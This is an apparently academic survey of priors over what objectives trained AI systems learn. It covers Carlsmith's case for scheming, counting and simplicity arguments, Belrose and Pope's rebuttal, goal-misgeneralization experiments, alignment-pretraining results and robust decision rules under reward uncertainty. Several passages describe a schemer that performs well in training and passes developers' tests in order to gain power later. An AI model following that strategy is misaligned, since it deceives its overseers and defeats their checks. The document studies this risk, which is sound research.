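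### Performing well for the sake of power

Much of the debate about this prior concerns scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) uses the word for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such an AI has to understand that it is in training. It also has to care about what happens after the current episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards it for results. Finally, performing well has to be a sensible way to gain power, perhaps because training would otherwise change the AI's goals.

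If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, models with several different goals would do well in training. One might want gold coins, another might want round gold objects but have only encountered ones that were coins, and a third might want the reward itself. A fourth, a schemer, might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and collect coins because it expects this to help it gain power. All four would behave the same way in training. The schemer would also behave well in many of the tests that developers might use to expose it, which makes informative evidence unusually hard to get.

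Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat above human level, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

### Counting goals

According to the counting argument for scheming, a non-schemer gets high reward only if it wants coins, reward or something that closely tracks them, while a schemer can get high reward if it wants almost anything over the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward. Under the strict version, this means SGD will probably produce a schemer unless there is some further reason to think otherwise.

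Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because that version treats individual models as equally likely when SGD might favour a whole class of them. The analogy is guessing where Bob had dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, weighting restaurants equally gives a 91% probability that he ate Chinese food, while weighting cuisines equally gives 50%. Neither figure is a good guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

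Counting goals also leaves out how strongly training selects among them. Factories build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may involve more than a million steps. But the steps can cancel it only if they favour non-schemers. Where a schemer and a coin-lover earn the same reward, the training signal favours neither, just as a thousand ordinary CoinRun levels left the odds between coin and edge unchanged. The selection would have to come from some other difference, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

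Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters. A model might perform well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility similar weight, since so few goals lead to it. Carlsmith finds the hazy argument persuasive, while admitting that it is unprincipled and informal.

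### Simple goals and the cost of pointing to them

The simplicity argument adds the premise that SGD favours simple solutions. If so, SGD should favour schemers, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and SGD could give it a very simple one, while a model that shares the developers' aims may need a complicated goal.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but doubts that the difference is large. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by how few weights a network uses to do something, rather than by how short a program could reproduce what it does, because a network that uses fewer weights on one thing has more left for earning reward. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the total. Even this overstates how many weights a simpler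 goal would save, because a schemer also has to understand concepts like honesty and reward to do well in training. The relevant number is how many weights it takes to point to a concept and make it the goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer takes about 50 bits, which at one weight per bit is 50 weights out of a trillion.

The importance of a 50-bit saving depends on how the simplicity bias works. The saving is negligible if simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses. But if SGD selected goals with probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is a goal's description length in bits, the saving would multiply the odds of the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD selects this way.

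Schemers also have to do more reasoning than other models, because they must work out that good performance serves their goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. Another rough calculation assumes that a network performs at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and that the first of these tasks takes ten of them. That task would use 0.1% of the computation, while avoiding a concept like honesty would save 0.0001% of the weights. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

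If maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, a strong simplicity bias would also tend to make training produce schemers with that goal, even if every task had been about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Goals that were prominent in training may be simpler for a model to adopt, but that should favour coins and reward most.

Counting and simplicity arguments are based only on the finished model, but the order of events in training could matter more. A model might acquire a long-term goal early on because pursuing it happens to earn reward, then begin scheming once it understands its situation. Alternatively, a model with a slightly wrong goal might come to understand training, and the easiest way to increase its reward could then be to turn it into a schemer. The second route requires a series of small changes that each raise the reward, and Carlsmith notes that such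 a series may not exist. A goal close to the intended one has an advantage because early training already pushed the model in that direction.

### The same count applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples, while one that generalises has to compute something fairly specific. By the same reasoning, SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits, but in practice networks usually generalise well.

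Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 possible functions from pairs to sums. Of these, about 10^430,096,561 get every training problem right. Belrose and Pope found the share that also gets more than half of the remaining problems right too small for their software to compute. With N remaining problems, an upper bound is

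2^N × 19,999^(−N/2) ≈ 10^(−185,000,000)

Yet networks trained on these problems do generalise to new ones.

If every function gets equal weight, the answers to different problems are independent, so getting a thousand sums right is no evidence about the next one. In the same way, the robot with independent priors learned nothing about sofas from rugs.

Ordinary training can find a network that generalizes well even when many other solutions fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for errors on held-out data. These networks had near-perfect accuracy in training but did no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary SGD passed many such solutions and ended at 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

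Belrose and Pope offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument. In their parody, a bias towards simplicity should favour an overfitting network, because it could do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer. This parallel is weaker because the network would have to store which 992 problems were in the training set. If they were picked at random, that takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a program for addition. A schemer follows one goal throughout, so it needs no such list, only some way of telling when it can safely act on that goal.

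The addition example defeats the strict argument if that argument gives equal probability to every function that fits the training data. It is less effective against the hazy argument. Defenders have replied that someone who knew nothing about SGD would have been right to take overfitting seriously. We have since learned that SGD favours functions with some property that overfitting functions lack, but this counts against scheming only if schemers lack the property too. If the property is simplicity, the conclusion depends on whether schemers are simpler, which is disputed.

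Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two other properties of deep networks that count against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which should be bad at the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The first argument is much weaker for a system that can already carry out long plans, because training has overcome whatever made long chains of reasoning unlikely. The second is more promising, but a network whose output varies smoothly with its raw input can still react sharply to a concept it has learned.

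### Indifference and whether goals are basic

Belrose and Pope object more broadly to the principle of indifference itself. They argue that coins and dice give equal probabilities because people design them that way. Treating every orientation of a thrown die as equally likely would predict that it often comes to rest on a corner.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it, perpendicular to the radius, gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. The problem has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. For trained systems, the post recommends studying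 the selection process instead of picking a convenient space of goals and counting within it.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would fill only a tiny share of almost any such space. The post's author objected that this argument counts spaces and so has the same flaw. The author's analogy was that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train systems.

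The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed keeping the principle of indifference but avoiding its paradoxes by applying it only to the more fundamental variable when one variable explains another. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, this rule would allow equal weights on goals but not on input-output functions. It would then be legitimate to count schemers but not overfitting functions, so the two counting arguments would no longer be parallel.

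Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's proposal and also argue that it wouldn't help, because goals aren't fundamental. In their view, a trained system learns many habits that different contexts activate, and people say it has a "goal" when the resulting behaviour can be described compactly. They doubt that training would produce a separate component whose goal could be replaced at will, since the system would have to keep information relevant to goals it never pursues.

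Even an explicit internal objective might describe the system badly. In one example, a hospital planner uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than become cunning at avoiding lawsuits.

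Belrose and Pope compare belief in inner goals with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so snapping at dots feeds the frog as well as snapping at flies. Fodor thought natural selection could not account for which of the two the frog was aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner goal to account for, because evolution and SGD only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations that are likely to come up.

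This answer removes one argument for equal weights on goals, but an observer still needs a prior to predict whether a frog will snap at drifting black specks that aren't flies, or where an agent will go when the coin in its level has been moved. Someone who denies that the frog or the agent has a real goal can put the prior on patterns of behaviour instead. Some behaviour also seems to come from an explicit goal, as when a person books a train because they want to be in Leeds by noon. If advanced systems plan this way, their goals would help explain what they do.

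Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% depends on conditions that theirs does not, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, the odds differ by a factor of about 330, and good behaviour in training, however much of it there is, would not narrow that gap.

### Counting settings of the weights

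Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that the addition example should count weight settings rather than functions, because SGD adjusts weights and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose 20 on-off switches determine what a network does. If a simple rule requires particular values for five of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ settings compute it. If a complicated rule requires particular values for 15, only 2⁵ settings compute it. A uniform prior over settings then favours the simple rule by 1,024 to 1, as a simplicity prior would for a difference of ten bits.

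Counting in this way no longer implies that networks overfit, but it is less clear whether it still favours scheming. One commenter argued that a random goal is simple to specify, because the process that sets the goal can leave its content to chance. Another asked what counting contributes once the analyst weights each goal by its complexity, since the weights then determine the result. The second view is more useful for setting a prior. The commenters who defended counting agreed that it needs a measure, but nobody in the exchange derived one for the goals of a real network.

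Chris Mingard and colleagues have studied this measure for simple functions. As Carlsmith describes their work, it treats SGD as an approximation to Bayesian sampling. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random initial weights computes the function f. Someone could draw random networks, without any training, until one fitted all the data D. The probability of ending up with f would be

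P(f | D) = P(f) / Σ P(g)

with the sum over all functions g that fit the data, including f. If SGD reaches each function about this often, its inductive bias mostly reflects how much of the initial weight space computes each function. The prior in Bayes' rule would then be something that experimenters could measure, at least for small networks.

Mingard reports evidence that random networks favour simple functions. One experiment used a fully connected network that takes many yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Functions with a lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure based on how well a string compresses, had higher probability. Mingard links this to a theoretical bound,

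P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where K(f) is the function's description length and c doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is almost empty. Given any distribution, one can assign short codes to its likely outcomes, so likely functions have short descriptions by construction. Mingard maintains that the result is not trivial. The experiment is more informative in either case, because Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't depend on the network. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it allows a simple function to be rare.

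A bias towards simple functions isn't necessarily a bias towards simple goals. "Always move right" is a simple function from screen images to moves, while finding a coin requires recognising one. Carlsmith also points out that simple hypotheses succeed in prediction partly because the world has simple patterns. A model's goals don't have to match anything in the world, so that explanation doesn't apply to them.

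### How many moved coins are enough

In CoinRun, training selected the simpler behaviour, since most agents kept running to the edge after the coin moved. Putting the coin in a different place in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller shares.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay used this result against the counting argument. A vast number of strange policies would have handled the 2% of altered levels correctly and failed elsewhere, but the agents learned to go for the coin. Both findings suggest a bias towards behaviour with a short description. In ordinary levels this bias favoured the edge over the coin, and in the mixed levels it favoured the coin over a policy with many exceptions.

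In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training in which informative levels are rarer. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for a proxy goal, such as reaching the edge, falls short on the true goal. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. With α = 0.01, it could do badly in every distinguishing level and still come within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training that stops within that margin could therefore produce such a policy. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and does not model which policy SGD would find.

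Their alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret over all mixtures of levels. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high for it to train on. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps moving the coin until ignoring it leads to high regret. A policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has expected regret of at most ε under any mixture, including the one it meets after deployment.

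Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in small mazes, where a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. The table shows the approximate share at which ordinary training began to generalise correctly in these mazes and in CoinRun.

| Task | What usually goes together in training | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
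|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese and the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | 10% |
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end | 2% or less |

The required share differs by a factor of ten between mazes with similar agents and the same training method, so 2% is not a general rule. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some at lower shares. The strongest method could edit levels as well as replay them, and it calculated regret using the exact best return for each level. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. Even when the original mixture contained none of these levels, it could still work if its edits could create some.

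In practice, developers rarely know the best possible return. When the level-editing method had to estimate it from the highest return seen so far, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much return the agent was missing there. The approach also assumes that developers can build the unusual levels and have a reliable reward for them, which is easy for coins and cheese but much harder when they haven't decided what they want in the unusual case.

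### Dispositions that come from pretraining

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, which is its pretraining, and developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. Post-training may leave some dispositions undecided, and pretraining could settle them. A standard method of reinforcement learning makes this precise. It maximises reward minus τ times a measure of distance, the KL divergence, from the pretrained model. If π₀(x) is the pretrained model's probability of behaviour x and r(x) is its reward, the best policy is

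π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. As Belrose and Pope note, this is Bayesian inference with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two behaviours earn the same reward, their ratio stays what it was after pretraining. The formula describes an ideal optimum, however. In a real network, a change to the weights that improves one answer also alters many others.

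In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for a base model's distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour when someone prompts it to act as a particular persona. This prior is a property of the model, whereas an analyst's prior is a belief about the model. Evidence about one should still inform the other.

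Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. One model saw unfiltered text, and another saw text with most discussion of AI removed. The remaining two saw the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose misaligned actions, and in the other's they chose aligned actions.

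The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

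| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. Removing discussion of AI also helped. The evidence that misaligned examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the rate by only six points, and only on questions that resembled the added documents. With two options presented in both orders, random answers would score 50%, so a model at 45% or 51% may have no clear preference, or it may have strong preferences that differ from question to question.

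Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen aligned examples. The model that had seen misaligned examples now did better than the unfiltered one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. An analyst who knew only whether the pretraining text was good or bad couldn't have predicted the final ranking.

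Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding the aligned examples only in the last 1% of base training used about a tenth as much synthetic text and led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

The researchers trained each version once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. They didn't use the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that is now common at leading laboratories, and the safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned misuse, not deception or power-seeking. The questions also only require a model to choose between two described actions, whereas a real task would require it to plan and act. In a separate test, the aligned examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow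 unsafe data behaves badly more broadly.

A capable schemer would also choose the aligned action on most of these questions. The results are therefore evidence about which character a model tends to portray by default, but much weaker evidence about whether that character is sincere.

### From experiments to prior weights

For an agent trained from scratch in CoinRun with the coin always at the edge, the experiments support a prior well above 0.5 for the edge objective, so 0.01 is far too low. If the coin was elsewhere in 2% of levels, the edge objective should get a low prior.

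Applying such results to a different system requires a judgement about how similar it is. Suppose an auditor thinks that small agents pursue the proxy 80% of the time when training never separates it from the true goal. Without that evidence, the auditor would have given the proxy a 10% chance in the new system. If the auditor is 90% confident that the small agents are a good guide, the prior for the proxy is

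0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

With 30% confidence, it is 0.31. Repeating the small experiment a hundred times would make the 80% figure more precise but would hardly help in choosing between 90% and 30% confidence. Experiments on systems of intermediate size would help more, because they could show whether the result changes with scale.

Confidence should be low when the new system is a frontier language model. The CoinRun and maze agents started from random weights and had to learn to recognise a coin or cheese from reward alone, so a direction or a corner may have been easier to learn. A language model has concepts of all of these before reward training begins, and Carlsmith estimates that pointing to one concept instead of another may add very little complexity. The model also has some idea of what developers usually want, which could make the intended goal more likely or make the model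 better at appearing to have it.

Small agents also can't scheme, as a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out about the CoinRun agents. Experiments on them therefore give no estimate of how often training produces schemers, and a remedy that works on them may not work on a system that can scheme. Suppose a more capable agent has three candidate objectives: the coin objective with a prior of 0.6, the edge objective with 0.3 and scheming with 0.1. The developers move the coin, and the agent goes to it. With β = 2.2, this has a probability of 0.9 under the coin objective, 0.1 under the edge objective and 0.9 for a schemer that knows it is in training. The posteriors are 0.82, 0.05 and 0.14. More levels with the same result would bring the edge objective close to zero and leave scheming at 0.14, one sixth as probable as the coin objective, the same ratio as in the auditor's prior.

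## Choosing actions when the objective stays undecided

A household robot may have to carry muddy boots past the sofa before anyone has told it whether mud there matters. A developer may have to decide whether to release a model while an auditor still thinks there is a 14% chance that it is scheming. Both need a rule for choosing an action when the posterior leaves the objective uncertain. Most such rules come from work on what a person wants an AI to do, but Bayesian bounds on harm apply equally well to a trained system whose objective is in doubt.

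### Acting on the mean reward

The usual rule is to maximise expected return, averaging over the posterior and chance events. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent following this rule can replace the posterior with a single reward function, the posterior mean.

The proof is short. For a fixed policy π and rewards that depend on the state, the expected return from state s is a weighted sum,

V_π(s, R) = Σ w(s′) × R(s′)

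where w(s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on R, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V_π(s, R)] = Σ w(s′) × E[R(s′)]

The right-hand side is the return π would have if the mean reward were the true one. A policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return. It also has the lowest expected regret from each state, because regret is the best possible return under R minus V_π(s, R), and the best possible return doesn't depend on π.

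Ramachandran and Amir claim slightly more than this proof supports. They combine the regrets in different states using a p-norm and state that the same policy minimises the expected norm for every p. This is true for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the regrets, but it can fail for other values. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. In one state, option A has regrets of 0 and 1 under the two functions, and option B has 1.1 and 0. In another state, C has 1 and 0, and D has 0 and 1.1. A and C have the higher mean rewards, and their regrets add up to 1 under either function, while those of A and D add up to 1.05 on average. But when p = ∞, only the larger of the two regrets counts, so A and C average 1, while A and D average 0.55.

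The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts, and its result depends on the scale of each candidate objective. For example, an agent might assign probability 0.9 to an objective worth 1 at the coin and 0.1 to an objective worth 10 at the edge. The mean reward is then 0.9 at the coin and 1 at the edge, so the agent heads for the edge. Dividing the second objective by ten doesn't change which behaviour is optimal for that objective, but it lowers the mean at the edge to 0.1, so the agent heads for the coin instead.

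If the prior treats the weights as independent with mean zero, the mean for a feature that the data never tested stays at zero, and the agent acts as if the feature didn't matter. If the data never tested walking on the sofa, a robot with this prior will cross it in muddy boots to save a few seconds. The standard deviation of the sofa weight could be 1 or 100 without changing this, because only the mean affects the robot's choice. Using a zero mean therefore amounts to assuming that unfamiliar things are, on average, as good as they are bad. This seems a poor assumption in a living room that somebody has already arranged to their liking, since unfamiliar changes are more likely to make it worse.

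### Three rules for the coin and the edge

Suppose a robot has watched someone play ordinary CoinRun levels and now has to play for them in a level where the coin and the edge are in different places. The person puts one weight on reaching the coin and another on reaching the edge. Both weights are between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1, and the robot's prior over them is symmetric. The robot can reach the coin or the edge but not both, or it can take a safe option worth 0.4 to the person whatever their weights are. It could also choose between the two goals at random with equal probability.

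| Option | Expected reward | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe option | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Even mix of coin and edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either goal has a higher expected reward than the safe option. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward and can't randomise takes the safe option, and so does one that minimises its largest regret. Both would do so even if the safe option were worth only 0.01.

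Randomising equally between the coin and the edge gives an expected reward of 0.5 whatever the weights are, because half of w(coin) plus half of w(edge) is always 0.5. This mix beats the safe option on all three measures, and would beat any safe option worth less than 0.5.

Mixing might be little comfort to someone who cares only about coins, since they have a 50% chance of getting nothing in any one level. The case for it is stronger when there are many levels. With 100 levels, the robot can go to the coin in 50 and the edge in the other 50, for a total of 50 under any weights, compared with 40 from the safe option.

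Awkwardly, an option nobody chooses can reverse a decision under minimax regret. If the edge were out of reach, the coin's largest regret would be 0.4, for a person who doesn't value coins and would have preferred the safe option. The safe option's largest regret would still be 0.6, so the robot would go for the coin. Making the edge reachable raises the coin's largest regret to 1, so the robot switches to the safe option.

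Worst-case reward depends on where the analyst puts zero on each candidate's reward scale. Suppose a bold action is worth 10 under one candidate and 0 under another, while a timid one is worth 0.1 under both. The worst-case rule picks the timid action. Adding 1 to both actions under the second candidate does not change what that candidate implies, but the worst cases are now 1 for the bold action and 0.1 for the timid one, so the rule picks the bold action. Regret compares actions under the same candidate, so the added constant cancels, and the bold action has the smaller maximum regret both times.

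### Regret over a set of reward functions

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend minimax regret from single choices to whole policies. They assume only that the reward lies in some feasible set, which might come from a user's rough bounds or from observed behaviour. They then look for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over R of [max V_R − V_R(π)]

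where V_R(π) is the expected return of π under R. No policy can outperform the solution by more than this amount, whichever feasible reward turns out to be true.

Their method starts with a short list of awkward reward functions and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that list. It then searches the whole feasible set for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret. If that function raises the maximum regret, the method adds it to the list and repeats. An exact search is slow, so they also test a faster approximation, which had an average error well under 10%. The method allows randomised policies, so in the coin example it would choose the even mix.

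Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the idea to any use of an inferred reward. They object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimise it as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss. They instead choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task at hand. Ordinary CoinRun levels have an uninformativeness of 0 for playing another ordinary level and 0.5 for playing one where the coin has moved. If the uninformativeness is too high, the analyst must collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee.

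When the task is to report a reward function, the one that minimises the largest possible distance to the truth may lie outside the feasible set. If the only two candidates are "coin" and "edge", for example, this reward function weights them equally, so it matches neither.

Neither method uses a prior in the usual sense, but the analyst still has to choose the feasible set. That choice matters because a far-fetched candidate can determine the worst case, even if its prior probability would be too small to have much effect on an expected value.

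### A stated reward as evidence

Sometimes the designer has already written a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it, and a robot that maximises the reward literally may drive straight through it.

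Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the stated reward and w the true one, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ(w̃))

where φ(w̃) lists the average feature counts, such as steps on grass, for a robot that pursues w̃ in training. The posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer might have written. No robot can step on lava in a training environment without lava, so its feature count is zero for every possible w̃. The lava weight then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. Whatever number Alice happened to give lava, the robot treats it as uninformative.

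Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each alternative reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternatives. The second runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training.

Even with the posterior, a robot that maximises expected reward under a zero-mean prior would still drive through the lava, by the mean-reward theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the posterior and score each step of a path by the lowest reward that any sample gives it. They also tried scoring the whole path by the single sample that gives it the lowest total. Suppose one sample gives two unfamiliar terrains rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives −1 and 1. Crossing both terrains has a total of 0 under either sample, but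 the step-by-step rule scores it as −2, which is harsher than any objective the robot considers possible. The step-by-step rule was still much more reliable in their tests, because a small set of samples was more likely to include the worst case for each terrain separately than a single sample that was the worst case for all of them.

A worst-case rule of this kind also needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features are shifted so that one action has a reward of zero, the robot picks that action unless another is better under every sample. They compared three reference points. Giving the starting state a reward of zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average behaviour from training makes it fall back on what it would have done in training, and this worked best. The third compares each path with all the others available. They expect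 the right reference point to vary with the situation.

The experiments used grid worlds in which 5% of the test cells were lava and none of the training cells were. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reason to trust the weight on it. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This is the coin-and-edge problem again, because only the sum of the two sensors' weights can be inferred from training. Two harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per cell and no label for lava.

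The robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally. This was true in both simple versions and when the designer's reward was a function of the raw measurements. The robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and targets and then assigned rewards to its output. The classifier has to put every lava cell into one of those three categories, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one cell as a target.

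This kind of caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A designer can also choose a point between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose choosing the policy that maximises

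λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Here CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst cases in the posterior, such as the worst 5%. The method, BROIL, maximises return under the mean reward when λ = 1 and maximises only CVaR when λ = 0. Unlike the worst-case rule, it gives improbable bad candidates less weight.

Suppose the coin weight is uniform between 0 and 1. Going for the coin then has an expected reward of 0.5 and an average of 0.025 over the worst 5% of cases. The combined score is 0.025 + 0.475λ, which exceeds the safe option's 0.4 only if λ is above 0.79. But BROIL can randomise, so it would choose the even mix for any λ below 1, because the mix has no bad cases.

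Brown and colleagues tried the method on the problem of a factory deciding when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving parts in place costs little on average but occasionally costs a great deal, especially in older machines. The policy never replaced parts when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values gave up a little expected return for much better results in the worst 1% of cases.

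In a second test, a robot saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares and avoided red ones, then had to plan from a corner the demonstrator never visited. With λ = 0, BROIL took a shortcut through a red square because white squares might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When Brown and colleagues instead measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the λ = 0 policy avoided red completely. The posterior was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the choice of reference point.

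*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* reports that BROIL beat a fully adversarial method and maximum-entropy IRL on both expected return and robustness. The paper scored all the methods on samples from the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, which favours BROIL and doesn't show how it would perform if the posterior were wrong. The original version also needs a small, fully known environment, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) aims to remove that restriction.

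A similar adjustment appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward inferred from people's judgements. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward,

−τ × log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where the average is over the posterior for r, and τ again sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/2τ. A very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the worst case. Under the earlier Gaussian prior, the coin weight has mean 0.5 and variance 1/2, so going for the coin scores 0.5 − 0.25/τ and loses to the safe option if τ is below 2.5. The formula saves the developer from having to pick a separate level of caution. It doesn't check whether σ² is right, and for an untested feature σ² comes from the prior.

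### Sets of priors

The rules so far use one prior or none. An intermediate option is to use a set of priors, which statisticians call a credal set if it is closed and convex. The main reason to use a set, given in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), is that a uniform prior can represent either knowledge or ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair assigns 0.5 to heads, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin.

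*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes applying Bayes' rule to each prior in a set to get a set of posteriors. Suppose an auditor's prior probability that a trained agent has the edge objective ranges from 0.01 to 0.5. Runs in ordinary levels don't change this range, but one run to the edge in a level where the coin has been moved widens it to 0.08 to 0.9. If the auditor allows every prior strictly between 0 and 1, no finite number of runs narrows the range.

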